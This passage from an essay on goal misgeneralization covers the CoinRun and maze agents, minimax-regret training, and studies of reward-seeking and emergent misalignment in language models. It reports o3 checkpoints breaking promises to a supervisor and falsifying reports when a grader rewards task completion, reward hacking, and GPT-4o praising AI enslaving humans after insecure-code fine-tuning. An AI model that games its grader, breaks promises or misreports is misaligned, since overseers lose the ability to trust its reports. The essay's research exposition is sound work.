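One objection is that the word "goals" makes these agents' habits sound more purposeful than they are. Koch and colleagues' own tests of the CoinRun agent support this. One part of the agent chooses actions, and another, the critic, estimates future reward and guides training. Across 950 images, the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to the critic's estimates, which were highest near the wall at the end of the level. But when the researchers let the agent pass through that wall, it did so all 114 times it got there, leaving the place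 its critic rated highest. The two parts had learned different things, and neither had learned to value the coin.

The usual reply is that goals are defined by behaviour. Koch and colleagues say a system has a goal if describing it as pursuing that goal helps to predict what it does. Shah and colleagues also require that the system could do the intended task in the new situation after a little extra training, and they look for a non-trivial task that it already performs almost perfectly. Both definitions exclude an agent that acts at random, but neither requires the system to represent the goal internally or to want anything.

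Koch and colleagues tried to make this precise by comparing two explanations of an agent's path through a grid, that it was heading for some square or that it was reacting to whatever was in front of it. For paths that led reliably to the old location of the goal, they calculated a probability of 0.9999 that the agent was pursuing a goal. For paths that wandered at random until they met a memorised route, the probability was 0.07. The researchers had constructed these paths to be typical of each failure, so the result supports the classification method but does not show that any trained agent has a goal.

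The CoinRun agent might have only a tendency to move right and some reflexes for avoiding obstacles. The maze agent is harder to explain this way, because every maze needs a different route to the corner and its network contains a partial record of where the cheese is. The difference affects what we should expect in untested situations. An agent with a goal may find another route when its usual one is blocked, while an agent with only a habit may keep trying the blocked route.

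### Training on the levels that matter

If the problem is that training rarely includes situations in which the two goals come apart, a natural remedy is to look for such situations and train on them. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, studied a way to do this without knowing in advance what the wrong goal will be. It uses an agent's regret, which for each level is

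regret = best achievable score − the agent's score

Suppose an agent gets one point for reaching the cheese in a maze, and the cheese is in the corner in 99 per cent of training mazes. An agent that always goes to the corner averages at least 0.99 points, while a perfect agent averages 1. Training never finds exactly the best policy, and if it can end with any policy that averages within 0.02 points of the best, it can produce the agent that always goes to the corner. That agent may score zero in new mazes where the cheese is elsewhere.

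An adversary could instead choose the mazes to make the agent's regret as large as possible. Against the agent that goes to the corner, it picks only mazes with the cheese elsewhere, and the average regret can be a full point. Training that brings the worst possible regret to within 0.02 of its minimum therefore cannot end with this agent. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an agent trained this successfully will score within the same margin of the best on any mix of levels the adversary could have chosen.

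The adversary has to maximise regret because choosing the levels with the lowest scores would not always work. Some mazes have no route to the cheese, so every agent scores zero in them and learns nothing. Regret in these mazes is also zero, because no policy could have done better.

In practice, the adversary is another imperfect program. One version stores levels on which the agent has had high regret and reuses them. A more advanced version also edits those levels to make similar ones. The researchers tested both in three games modelled on those of Koch and colleagues, varying the share of training levels in which the two goals lead to different behaviour.

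Ordinary training on randomly drawn levels needed a share of about 10 per cent to succeed in the game with cheese in the corner and in the game with keys and chests. In a third game, where the false goal was a dish that usually held the cheese, 1 per cent was enough. In CoinRun, 2 per cent had made a large difference, so the amount of variety needed depends on the game. With cheese in the corner, every version that used regret succeeded at 1 per cent. The strongest version worked in all three games at every share above zero the researchers tested, down to one level in 100,000.

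That version had an unrealistic advantage, because it calculated the best achievable score exactly. Otherwise, the program has to estimate that score using the highest one the agent has achieved on the level. This estimate worked badly in the keys and chests game, because if an agent has never done well on a level with few chests, its estimated regret there is low. Ordinary training did better in that game than the advanced adversary with estimated regret.

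The method also depends on the designers being able to train the agent in the unusual levels and reward it correctly there. If they never thought about what the agent should do with spare keys, their reward for that case may be wrong too.

### When the stand-in is the grader

Developers train language models on many tasks and score the results with an automated grader. Doing what the grader rewards then coincides with doing the task, much as reaching the end of the level coincided with getting the coin. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model does the task or what the grader rewards when the two conflict. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

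They change the model's beliefs by training two copies of it on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents describe a grader that prefers single quotation marks in code and users who prefer double ones. The other copy's documents describe the reverse. Both marks work equally well in the programming language Python, so if each copy's code follows its grader's supposed preference, the belief about the grader is probably the reason. Documents about the grader alone would be less informative, because the model might assume that users want the same thing.

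To check the method, the researchers trained versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b to please a known party. The method correctly identified the versions trained to please the grader and OpenAI's leadership. But the version trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of the four tests. The researchers attribute this mainly to that version's weak training.

They then studied four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. Across 14 programming tests, the grader's influence grew during the run relative to that of users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law, which served as a control. The influence of those three relative to each other changed much less. The grader's growth was clear in two of the four main tests, and the results were mixed in the other two.

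Another test was about honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could then finish its task only by using it. The table shows how often it broke the promise. In each case, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as wanting the opposite of what the grader rewards.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
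| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The odds of a broken promise were higher when the grader rewarded finishing, by a factor of about 2 for the early version and about 68 for the late version. Before reading any documents, the late version had already broken its promise nearly as often as in the 87 per cent case, so the documents did not teach it to break promises. They mainly led it to keep its word nearly always once it believed that the grader valued honesty. A second test, on falsifying reports, gave a similar pattern.

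These figures are for unfinished versions of o3, so they do not show how the released model behaves. The growth may also depend on the model or the training. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), by the pseudonymous writer vigji, describes an attempt to repeat the study on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear in that attempt.

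More varied training, which helped in CoinRun, may not help here. A model that always does what the grader rewards has no regret on any task the grader scores, so an adversary looking for regret would find nothing to correct. Variety could even make the problem worse. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij and colleagues, Apollo Research, December 2026) introduces a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

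Suppose a training run allows 1,000 rewarded attempts. If they all come from one game, a trick that works only in that game can be reinforced 1,000 times. If they are spread evenly over 100 games, each game's trick can be reinforced only about ten times, while a habit of working out what the grader rewards can be reinforced in every game. *Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model, gives a similar result. With enough variety, reward-seeking dominates by the end of training however rare it was at the start, but the rarer it was, the more variety is needed.

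The argument applies equally to harmless skills that are useful everywhere, such as arithmetic, so it does not show that varied training must produce reward-seeking. It also gives little reason to expect reward-seeking in an agent trained on a single game, where training reinforces only tricks specific to that game, such as running to the right.

### Narrow training of broad models

A language model has already learned a great deal before anyone trains it on a narrow task, and the narrow training can change its behaviour elsewhere. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws that the assistant did not mention to the user. The resulting model gave disturbing answers to questions unrelated to code, including dangerous advice and praise for the idea of AI enslaving humans. It gave such answers about 20 per cent of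 the time on a small set of questions chosen to bring them out, so the rate in ordinary conversation would probably be lower.

The effect largely disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class, although the code was just as flawed. The behaviour that spread was apparently related to the deception that the original examples implied. The later version in *Nature*, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), reports misaligned answers in up to half of cases, depending on the model.

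Learning to cheat on tests can spread in a similar way. Højmark and colleagues cite work by Monte MacDiarmid and others in which training on open reward hacking increased misbehaviour in unrelated situations. Telling the model during training that the hack is acceptable reduces the effect but does not always remove it. Højmark and colleagues also compared two models with versions that others had trained to hack rewards. On one choice of programming style, the effect of beliefs about the grader was 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 in the version trained to hack rewards. For Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15 points.

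This evidence does not apply to a program such as AlphaZero. GPT-4o was trained on text about criminals, liars and hostile machines long before it was trained on the insecure code, so a small amount of further training could make it act more like them. The training data of a network trained only on chess contains no such characters. Training that network on bad moves might make it play badly in many positions, but could not make it hostile to people or enable it to give dangerous advice.

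A language model that can output only chess moves is a different case, because its training was broad. Further training on a narrow task could change how it would behave in conversation, and people might not notice the change until somebody gave the model a text box or a command line.
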